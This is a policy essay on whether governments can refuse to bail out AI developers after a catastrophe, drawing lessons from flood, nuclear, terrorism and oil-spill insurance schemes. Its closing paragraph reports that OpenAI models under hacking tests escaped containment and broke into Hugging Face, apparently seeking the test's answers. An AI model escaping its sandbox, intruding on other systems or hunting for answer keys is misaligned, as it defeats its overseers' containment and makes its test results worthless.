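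Politicians might keep a promise not to bail out AI companies if they expect voters to punish a bailout. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the perception that President Obama had rescued the bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves badly hurt his administration, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to bail out AI companies. However, the bank bailouts happened even though they were unpopular too.

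In a report for the Open Markets Institute, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer makes the more practical argument that "tech companies are not banks". OpenAI doesn't hold people's deposits, so a developer can go through Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy process in which a company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts. Few jobs would disappear directly, since OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008. Scherer would spend public money on workers, retirees and electricity customers rather than on rescuing developers.

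That is a good reason to think refusing to rescue a developer would be easier than refusing to rescue a bank. Scherer's further argument, that generative AI has brought no real economic benefit and so isn't worth saving, is much weaker and already looks dated. As AI becomes more useful, a developer's closure will hurt more people, and a government won't be able to keep refusing a rescue on the grounds that the product is worthless.

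A pledge against bailouts can also miss less obvious ones. Scherer distinguishes overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply the idea to a bill they say is full of favours for the AI industry. Calling that a bailout uses the word too broadly, since most industries would like a more favourable permitting law.

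After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the airlines cash and loan guarantees and limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they carried. Congress could limit an AI developer's liability in the same way after an accident. Such a limit might be worth more to the owners than any loan, and its supporters could truthfully say that the company had received no government money.

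### When the government owns shares

A government that owns part of a company has more to lose by letting it fail. By December 2026 the federal government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and the president had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. Such stakes may well outlast his presidency. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use them for their own goals.

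Several proposals would extend this to AI developers. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable in shares, so that the public could benefit from the wealth they create. Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company contribute 5 percent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion owes $60 billion in damages after an accident, so its shares are worthless. If the government pays the damages, the shares are worth $50 billion again. A government with no stake recovers none of its $60 billion, one with a 5 percent stake recovers $2.5 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake recovers $25 billion. A larger stake therefore makes a rescue look cheaper and makes it easier for a minister to describe the rescue as protecting the public's investment.

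Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that companies see this too. He suggests that they may want a public fund to hold their shares as a kind of insurance, since it may protect them from regulation and competition. A government that owned half of a developer would also lose money whenever it ordered that developer to delay a release.

The government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in 2025, gives some support to this suspicion. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board papers made public by a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a government lawyer had told Intel not to think of the deal as a negotiation. The board was also advised to consider "benefits of having a friend in this administration", including help with finding customers. Intel seems to have agreed mostly under pressure,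 but its directors had reason to expect favours in return.

Public shareholdings still have some merits. If the government owns half of a company, it bears half the cost of the company's safety tests and half its losses in an accident, so the stake alone needn't make the other owners less careful. The public also gets a share of the profits, which is more than it gets for an ordinary implicit guarantee. And a stake that the government takes in exchange for a rescue can punish the old owners by leaving them with a smaller share of the company. The commitment problem arises with stakes that the government already holds when the accident happens.

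### Refusing the company and refusing the public

The banking record is much stronger evidence for Trout's claim that a state can't refuse to help victims than for the claim that it can't let a critical industry fail. If a government can wipe out the owners of Silicon Valley Bank, it can probably do the same to the owners of an AI developer.

No government could defend leaving hospitals closed after an AI-assisted attack in order to deter developers. It also wouldn't work, because the developers, not the hospitals, decided how long to test the model. Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors had at least chosen their bank, and officials were still unwilling to let them lose money. The title of Casar's resolution distinguishes companies from victims, combining a refusal to support failing companies with support for "all harmed Americans".

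A flat refusal to bail out developers would therefore remove only part of the implicit guarantee. The state would still contain the attack and repair the damage, sparing the developer any of those costs it would otherwise have had to pay.

The two kinds of help could also be hard to separate during an emergency. If a developer's AI agents are attacking power grids, the only people who know how to stop them may work for that developer. The government might have to keep the company running for some weeks, even if it is bankrupt. But it could do this by paying the engineers and the electricity bill directly, without promising the shareholders anything.

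### Keeping the service and wiping out the owners

Bank resolution can wipe out a failed bank's shareholders over a weekend and still let customers use their accounts on Monday. A similar process would be attractive for a developer whose models run parts of hospitals and power grids. In the earlier example of a developer with $800 billion to lose, the company dropped its safety tests when a rescue would leave shareholders with part of their stake. If the state keeps the service running but shareholders lose everything, the tests are still worth running for the company.

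Ordinary bankruptcy can sometimes keep a company running while wiping out its shareholders. United Airlines kept flying through more than three years of bankruptcy after 2002, while its old shares became worthless. In 2009 the US Treasury financed General Motors through its bankruptcy, guaranteed the warranties on its cars and took most of the new company's shares. The factories kept working and the old shareholders got practically nothing, but the Treasury lost more than $10 billion. A developer that was losing money when it failed would also need such a lender, and after an AI catastrophe the state might be the only one willing.

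In the example of the company worth $50 billion that owes $60 billion in damages, the victims could become its owners. The state would then have to pay only $10 billion, instead of $60 billion, to compensate them fully. But if lenders with a legal claim on the data centres took $30 billion first, the victims would get only $20 billion. People injured in crashes before General Motors' reorganisation had a similar problem, because the new company left their claims with the old one, which could pay only part of what it owed.

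A bank's deposits are also easier to save than a developer's service. Any healthy bank can take over the deposits, and they don't become dangerous because the first bank was badly run. A model that has just caused a disaster may have to be shut down, and then the hospitals that depend on it lose the service no matter who owns the developer. They could switch to a competitor if it offered a similar model without the same flaw, but that would take preparation.

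An administrator might also struggle to keep staff. The engineers who understand the model often hold shares in the company, and if those shares become worthless they may leave for a rival, as almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do when its board fired Altman. The administrator would have to pay some of them well to stay, perhaps including people who helped cause the accident.

Selling the company to a competitor would be quicker, as it was with Credit Suisse. But that sale left Switzerland with a single giant bank, UBS, whose assets were roughly twice the country's annual output, so refusing to rescue it would now be harder than refusing to rescue either bank was before. For much the same reason, Scherer wants regulators to stop Google or Microsoft from buying a failed developer cheaply. However, few other buyers would have the computing power and staff to run its models.

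Most of these problems are easier to deal with before a failure. A developer could write a living will, listing the customers who couldn't safely lose the service and naming who would run or replace each model. Regulators could require it to set aside enough money to operate for several months, and to borrow partly through bonds that would convert into shares if it failed. Hospitals could test whether they can manage with another model or with none. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), wants lawmakers to prepare now for a crash instead of improvising during one. Credit Suisse had a living will, but the Swiss government didn't use it, so a plan for an AI developer would need to be one that officials were prepared to carry out quickly in a crisis.

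## How other industries were made to carry part of the cost

A government that will pay for disasters anyway can still make those who create the danger cover some of the cost. The United States has tried this with floods, nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and oil spills. Each scheme raises money, but raising money does little to reduce moral hazard unless careful people pay less than careless ones.

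### Flood insurance priced house by house

Until 2021 the National Flood Insurance Program set most premiums largely by a house's zone on FEMA's flood map, so the owner of a house beside a river could pay much the same as someone several streets away. According to the Society of Actuaries' *The NFIP*, this method ignored some sources of flooding and left out catastrophic floods. The program also gave discounts to houses older than the local map, and to owners whose premiums would have risen when a new map put them in a more dangerous zone.

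Under the new method, called Risk Rating 2.0, FEMA bases each premium on the damage it expects at that address. It considers more kinds of flooding and the cost of rebuilding the house, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2023). The distance to water, the type of foundation and the height of the ground floor all affect the price. An owner can lower the premium a little by moving heating or electrical equipment upstairs, but much of the price depends on where the house stands, which is hard to change once the house is built. FEMA began using the method for new policies in October 2021 and had extended it to every policy by April 2023.

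Many flood insurance premiums had been far too low. In December 2022 the median was $689 a year and needed to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in HSToday's *GAO Asks Congress to Consider a Means-Based Flood Assistance Program*. About a third of policyholders already paid the full price, and many of those had seen their premiums fall. But GAO found that 9 percent would eventually need increases of more than 300 percent.

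The law limits most increases to 18 percent a year. A household that pays $1,000 for cover worth $4,000 will need nine annual increases to reach the full price, and in the meantime the programme will collect about $14,000 less than the cover costs. GAO estimated that it would take until 2037 for 95 percent of policies to reach full price, and that the shortfall until then would be $27 billion, which is more than the programme now owes the Treasury. GAO suggested that Congress help poorer households with their premiums instead of capping everyone's increases, because a cap also benefits owners of expensive beach houses.

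Higher prices drove some customers away. The programme was already losing customers before 2021, so instead of just counting policies, a study led by Jesse Gourevitch of the Environmental Defense Fund compared ZIP codes that faced large premium increases with those that faced smaller ones (Carrier Management, 2025). Sales of new policies fell by 11 to 39 percent after the reform and renewals by 5 to 13 percent, depending on how much premiums rose. The declines were largest in poorer areas, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *FEMA's Risk Rating 2.0 Is Reshaping Flood Insurance*. But ordinary home insurance was also becoming much more expensive, and if its price rose fastest in the same places, that may explain part of the difference.

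FEMA had already forecast in 2021 that one in five flood insurance policyholders would leave within ten years, according to a letter from three senators reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cassidy, Hyde-Smith, Wicker Want GAO Study of New Flood Program*.

A family that drops its insurance when premiums rise usually stays in the same house. If the house floods, the family will depend on disaster relief, so it will have moved from a backstop that charged too little to one that charges nothing. When floods in Washington state forced more than 100,000 people to evacuate in 2025, the whole state had fewer than 30,000 federal flood policies. The fall in policies shows that people can escape a risk-based price if they are free to go without cover and still expect help. Higher premiums may still discourage people from building in dangerous places, as the Coastal Barrier Resources Act did by withdrawing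 support altogether, but the fall in policies isn't evidence of that.

### Reactor owners who pay for one another's accidents

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because private insurers would cover only $60 million for each one. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the government to pay up to $500 million more and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

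The government charged a fee for this promise, but the fee did not encourage care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that it depended only on a plant's maximum power output. The fee might have influenced how large a plant a utility built, but the utility paid the same whether it ran the plant well or badly.

Critics called the promise a subsidy, and by 1975 the industry was becoming large enough to manage without it. Congress made the owner of every large reactor liable for up to $5 million after a serious accident at anyone's plant. As utilities built more reactors, their liability replaced the government's. In 1982 the number of reactors reached 80, so the owners could supply $400 million. Private insurers had by then raised their cover to $160 million, which brought the total to the original $560 million, and the government stopped indemnifying large plants.

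Each large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion.

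If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion, private insurance would cover the first $500 million and reactor owners would owe $100 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports a payment limit of $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the owners could take more than four years to pay, and victims might have to wait. If the accident cost $50 billion, about $34 billion would remain uncovered. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

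An accident could easily exceed the limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, or about $70 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the reactors. The American system has never faced claims on that scale. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and no accident has required reactor owners to contribute to damages from another owner's reactor.

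The shared payments don't depend on how careful each owner is either. A company that caused a $10 billion accident would owe the same $100 million per reactor as every other owner. It would still have good reason to be careful, because it would lose the plant. The owner of Three Mile Island, for example, had $300 million of property insurance and faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion.

Private insurance rewards care more directly. The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and can add a surcharge to the premiums of those that do badly. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the safety scores of the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The insurers therefore seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, though this doesn't prove the surcharges made any plant safer.

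The insurers also took the danger more seriously than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the leading government estimate was once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of the accident record that found the insurers' figure more accurate. American plants have since run for thousands of reactor-years without another meltdown, so the insurers may have been too pessimistic, or the plants may have become much safer.

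After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry tied plant owners' costs more closely to how safely they ran their plants. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, and in 1980 plant owners set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which at first covered the cost of buying electricity while a damaged plant was shut. Because the insured plant owners own the insurer, they pay for a careless member's claims and have a reason to keep that member out or make it improve. The insurer also considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

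Reactor owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, but they had little money at stake. If they thought a major accident somewhere had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a liability of $5 million per reactor had an expected cost of about $50,000 a year, which would hardly have paid for one inspector. The backlash after Three Mile Island showed them that they could lose far more. A rule that makes companies share liability may therefore need to put a lot of money at risk before they start to police one another.

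### Terrorism losses shared with the Treasury

Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, paid roughly two thirds of that. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism or charge very high prices for it. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

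In 2002 Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers may decline it, and the government reinsures part of the risk. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. Above that, it pays 20 percent of its losses and the government pays 80 percent. Once total losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither has to pay any more.

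Insurers pay no premium for this reinsurance (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The government later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The amount it must recover depends on a threshold, about $58.7 billion for 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026*).

Suppose an attack costs $50 billion, of which insurers pay $30 billion and the government $20 billion. Because the total is below the $58.7 billion threshold, the Treasury must recover the government's whole share, and the law requires it to collect 140 percent of that amount, or $28 billion. If the attack costs $90 billion and insurers pay $35 billion, the government pays $55 billion but must recover only $23.7 billion, the difference between the insurers' share and the threshold. The Treasury may recover the other $31.3 billion, but the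 surcharges it uses to do so can't raise premiums by more than 3 percent a year.

The surcharges spread the cost over businesses that had nothing to do with the attack. A warehouse in Nebraska with good security pays the same percentage as an office tower with none, so the surcharge gives neither owner a reason to improve security.

The free reinsurance could also encourage insurers to take more risk. Suppose an insurer has a deductible of $200 million and covers ten buildings worth $200 million each. It can choose buildings in ten different cities or ten neighbouring buildings in one city. Each city has the same small chance of an attack that would destroy every building the insurer covers there.

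| | Ten cities | One city |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | Ten times as high | As for a single city |
| Insured loss in one attack | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Insurer pays | $200 million | $560 million |
| Government pays | Nothing | $1.44 billion |

Without government cover, the insurer would lose the same amount on average whether the ten buildings were in one city or spread across ten, and it would probably prefer ten cities because a $2 billion loss might ruin it. With the cover, insuring ten buildings in one city costs the insurer only 28 percent as much on average, and taxpayers or other policyholders bear the rest.

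Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for this kind of behaviour in data on hundreds of commercial firms. They compared how widely insurers spread their terrorism cover with how widely they spread their ordinary property cover, which has no government backstop, and concluded that the government's involvement made insurers diversify less. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of cover differ in other ways too, but the result fits the incentive well. If a backstop works through insurers, the insurers may need monitoring as much as their customers do.

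Cheap reinsurance may also have kept the price of cover too low. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006), in *How Does the Corporate World Cope with Mega-Terrorism?*, found that the average American company paid less than half what German companies paid for roughly comparable cover. This puzzled them because many people considered the United States the more likely target. A low price gives the owner of a prominent building less reason to invest in security, though the comparison doesn't show how owners responded.

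Congress has gradually made insurers bear more of the terrorism risk. The deductible rose from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent, and the losses needed to trigger payments rose from $5 million to $200 million (Naamane 2025, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a GAO statement). A broker and an industry association told GAO that insurers had been able to adjust because the changes were slow and expected. The Treasury estimates that insurers earned about $64 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, and the programme has never had to pay a claim.

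The programme was due to expire at the end of 2027. The House voted on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September without opposition (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026), so the chambers still had to agree on one version.

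The programme would probably not cover most AI-assisted cyberattacks. Naamane says the Treasury can certify only attacks that are violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure, that aim to coerce the population or the government, and that do damage in the United States or certain places abroad. An attack that shuts down a hospital for ransom might not qualify, however much harm it did, because the attacker wants money. An accident with no attacker couldn't qualify. Naamane also warns that a federal backstop for cyberattacks could lead companies to rely on the government instead of securing their systems, and mentions a proposal to make help conditional on security standards.

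### Oil companies that pay for their own spills

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and for damage to others. The government can act first, using money from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, and bill the company later. The fund also compensates victims when the company can't or won't pay.

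The fund has relied mainly on a tax on crude oil, which Congress set at 9 cents a barrel from 2017. A company with an excellent safety record pays the same rate as one with a poor record. On oil that sells for $70 a barrel, the tax adds about 0.13 percent to the price, so it does almost nothing to reduce drilling. Congress has also let the tax lapse several times, once for more than a decade, and its 2020 extension ran only to the end of 2025.

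Liability depends much more on how a company behaves, but the law caps it. The owner of an offshore well must pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, but its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, is capped at about $168 million, up from $75 million in 2010. The cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The damage far exceeded the $75 million limit on BP's liability. BP soon said it would pay legitimate claims regardless of the limit, and under strong pressure from the White House it agreed to set aside $20 billion for them. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so the limit wouldn't have protected it anyway.

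BP repaid most of what the spill cost the government. The Coast Guard billed BP and its partners for the federal response while it was still under way, and BP paid. In 2016 a court approved BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. It included a $5.5 billion penalty, about $8 billion to restore wildlife and coastline, and money for public costs that BP had not yet repaid. Including clean-up, private claims and criminal fines, the spill cost the company more than $65 billion.

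Taxpayers still bore part of the settlement's cost. The settlement barred BP from deducting the $5.5 billion penalty from its taxable profits, but allowed it to deduct most of the rest. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate then in force, a deduction of $15 billion would have saved BP about $5.3 billion.

BP also paid because it had the money, having made a profit of more than $16 billion in the year before the spill. Taylor Energy was a much smaller company, and its wells in the Gulf leaked for well over a decade after a hurricane toppled its platform in 2004. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to hand over its remaining assets and close down, so the cost of any further damage would fall on the fund or the victims.

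It is hard to say how much the threat of such bills prevents spills. Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after 1990, but the same Act required them to have double hulls, which make leaks less likely in a collision. And BP was grossly negligent even though this exposed it to unlimited liability.

The spill did change who paid for emergency equipment. BP had no proven way to cap a leaking well at that depth and spent weeks trying one method after another. Afterwards, regulators required companies to show they had access to suitable equipment before drilling in deep water. Four large oil companies committed $1 billion to a joint venture that would keep it ready. The industry now pays for this equipment even in years without a spill, which addresses the problem of standby costs that Trout raised in his remarks on Deepwater Horizon.

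### Which charges reward care

The table separates the charges within each scheme, because some of them reward care and others don't.

| Charge | Who pays | When | Does more care lower the charge? | What the public may still bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood premiums | Insured households | Before | A little, though location matters more | Programme debts and relief for the uninsured |
| Private nuclear insurance | The plant's owner | Before | Yes, through inspections | Little, because other owners pay next |
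| Shared nuclear payments | All reactor owners | After | Only by making an accident less likely | Damage above about $16 billion |
| Terrorism deductible and 20 percent share | Insurers | After | Yes, if they spread their risks | 80 percent of the rest, at first |
| Terrorism surcharge | Commercial policyholders | After | No | Whatever the Treasury chooses not to recover |
| Oil tax | Oil companies | Before | No | Costs beyond what the fund holds |
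| Oil spill liability | The responsible company | After | Yes, by preventing spills | Whatever the company can't pay or the law excuses |

To charge for a risk before an accident, someone has to estimate it. FEMA can do this for houses because it has records of many floods, and nuclear insurers can send inspectors to a few dozen sites. Where nobody can make a good estimate, a government tends to charge by something easy to measure, such as barrels of oil or a plant's power output, which has little to do with how careful the operator is. Legislators are also tempted to keep charges low while nothing is going wrong, as Congress did with flood premiums and the oil tax.

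A bill sent after the accident requires no forecast, and it goes to the company that caused the harm. But it works only if that company can pay, so it deters a company like BP much better than one like Taylor Energy. Spreading the bill over the whole industry makes victims more likely to get their money, but it also makes careful companies pay for the careless one. The 2023 charge on banks put even more of the burden on other companies, because the banks that had failed paid nothing.

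Sharing a bill can still encourage companies to take care if they can influence one another's conduct. The owners of 95 reactors could inspect each other's plants and threaten to expose a bad operator. The businesses that would pay a terrorism surcharge lack that influence, because there are far too many of them and none can do much to prevent an attack on another's building.

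## The case for charging AI developers for the backstop

A government that can't refuse to help after an AI catastrophe could at least charge developers for that help in advance. Supporters of such a charge think the public already covers the industry's catastrophe risk and gets nothing in return. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for an insurance system that moves some of the cost of a catastrophe from taxpayers to the companies that create the risk. Several of them work for Trout's employer, which sells AI insurance.

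Developers could rely more confidently on a written guarantee than on an unwritten one, so making the backstop explicit without charging for it would weaken their caution further. The case for an explicit backstop therefore depends on how much developers pay for it and whether careful ones pay less.

### What private insurers leave uncovered

By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of insurance against emerging AI risks. That seems to be near the most that insurers will offer a frontier developer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. Insurers are also removing AI coverage from the ordinary policies of businesses that use AI. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to do so, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests.

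Insurers worry that one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive when the losses come together.

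CSIS is mainly concerned that businesses won't adopt AI they can't insure. But an uninsured developer has more reason to be careful than an insured one, because it has to pay damages from its own money. The lack of insurance matters more to victims, who may get nothing once that money runs out.

### Charging before an accident

In 2024 Trout proposed that the government charge developers a fee for every training run above a certain amount of computing power and, in return, cover the damage from catastrophes too large to insure. Participation would be compulsory. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a yearly survey.

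Developers know a lot about their own models, but they would save money by understating the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening. The experts predict on average that 30 percent of them will say yes, but 45 percent do. "Yes" is one and a half times as common as predicted, so the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. Those who said no receive a penalty because their answer is less common than predicted.

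This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will expect more colleagues to be worried than the average respondent does, and so will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. An expert who has seen reassuring results has the same reason to say no. This works only if each expert believes that most of the others are answering honestly, so Trout proposes that independent experts greatly outnumber the developers.

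The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers might still agree to understate the risks to lower one another's fees, but each could collect a bonus for honesty and raise its competitors' fees by breaking the agreement. Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

The method can't check anyone's answer against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If all the experts share a mistaken belief, they can answer honestly, collect their rewards and still produce the wrong fee. Trout says that the available studies support the theory but that it needs more testing.

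Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. A fee based only on the answer would encourage a developer to train a smaller model, but not to test it for longer. The old nuclear fee had much the same problem because it depended on a plant's power output. To reward testing, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, and outside experts would need enough access to judge them.

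Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors can use the results. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government gives more money to projects that several developers support. It adds up the square roots of the developers' contributions and squares the sum to get the project's total budget. A project that gets $16 million from one developer receives no public money. If four developers give $4 million each, the budget is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or $64 million, and the government supplies $48 million of it. Two developers could exploit this by secretly agreeing to support each other's projects, which would be hard to prevent in an industry with so few large companies.

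In 2025 Trout recommended compulsory private insurance instead. Only the few developers at the frontier would need it, and only for specified catastrophes, but each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion. Insurers couldn't exclude weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't use a "captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers only its parent, because a captive has little independence and would do little to restrain the developer.

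Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry about $100 million each in coverage against all kinds of harm. Under that mandate, insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small claims and probably wait for losses before working out the right price. With a few very large policies, they would have good reason to study the risk beforehand.

Hardly anyone would sell such a policy now. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might cover a developer for several hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects few if any insurers to offer much more than $500 million. The developers could instead form a mutual insurer, as reactor owners did. If they refused, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably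 charge more.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) favors the mutual partly because its members could share the cost of safety research and put pressure on careless companies. Federal law already protects insurers from many antitrust claims, but the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer.

A mutual may work less well for AI developers than the nuclear precedent suggests. Most American utilities sold electricity in separate regions when they formed theirs, so inspecting one another's plants didn't help them take each other's customers. AI developers compete directly, and a mutual might need to examine models they hadn't released yet. Its engineers would have to keep what they learned secret from the other developers that owned the mutual.

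A $2 billion policy also covers very little of a catastrophe that costs trillions. Once damage passes the policy's limit, the insurer pays the same amount however much worse the accident gets. It still wants to prevent the accident, but has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a $3 trillion disaster than an equally likely $2 billion one. Trout thinks this may matter little if the precautions would be much the same in both cases.

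Catastrophe bonds would draw on investors' money rather than insurers' capital. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a high rate of interest. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their investment. If no such disaster occurred before the bonds matured, they would get their money back.

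The interest would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand 10 to 14 percent in interest because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support roughly $350 million to $500 million in bonds. Even $500 million would cover only one six-thousandth of the losses from a $3 trillion disaster. AI Frontiers expects the market to grow to several billion dollars, which would still be small compared with those losses.

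The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to decide would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but that event might cause no disaster, or a disaster might happen without it. Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less about the models than the developers do, so someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. A bond surcharge can reward care only if the safety index measures care well.

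### Sending the bill afterwards

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the rest of the industry pay any damages a bankrupt developer can't. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes $300 billion of damage. Its four rivals would owe the remaining $200 billion, in proportion to how risky each was. If the government assigned them shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would pay $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion.

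The developer that caused the accident loses its $100 billion either way, so the rule doesn't directly make it more careful. Friedman expects the pressure to come from its rivals, which would have a strong reason to watch it, share safety tools and agree on common standards. They might also form a mutual to protect themselves from the new liability, which is one way to get the insurer Trout wants without a mandate.

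A developer could lower its share of other companies' bills by becoming safer only if the formula measured safety. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how large a company is. Under that formula, a developer would owe less if it cut its computing power but not if it doubled its testing. Other developers might also be unable to pay their shares, since a catastrophe that frightened customers and investors away from AI would reduce the value of every developer at once.

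To guard against moral hazard, Friedman would make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything. But Friedman also suggests it may sometimes be better to keep that developer in business, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. That exception would turn the scheme into a bailout by competitors. German banks whose associations paid for rescues took more risk when they expected to be rescued, even though the money didn't come from taxpayers. Friedman proposes treating the rivals' payments as loans in such cases, which would help if the rescued company could repay them.

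The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for near-catastrophes. If a smaller accident revealed a danger of something much worse, a court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. These damages would reflect the risk the developer had imposed on others, including the risk of harm too large for it to pay for.

Suppose a developer's careless practice has a 1 percent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would leave $2.2 trillion of damage unpaid. The expected unpaid damage is $220 million. To make the developer take that into account, a jury would have to award $22 billion after the small accident, because a 1 percent chance of paying $22 billion also costs $220 million on average. If the jury thought the catastrophe ten times as likely, it would award $220 billion, and nobody has the evidence to choose confidently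 between those figures.

Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitution's guarantee of due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be acceptable. If the victims in this example had lost $10 million, the $22 billion award would be 2,200 times their compensation. Trout also fears that developers would respond to such uncertain penalties by hiring better lawyers.

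The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why Weil's idea is attractive and why it would be hard to apply. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with their safeguards switched off, when the models escaped through an unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test's answers there. The attack caused no substantial harm, according to CSIS, so a claim for ordinary damages might be small. Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the same failures of containment could lead to far worse accidents. But a court would have to decide how close this attack had come to a catastrophe, and could do so only if Hugging Face sued.

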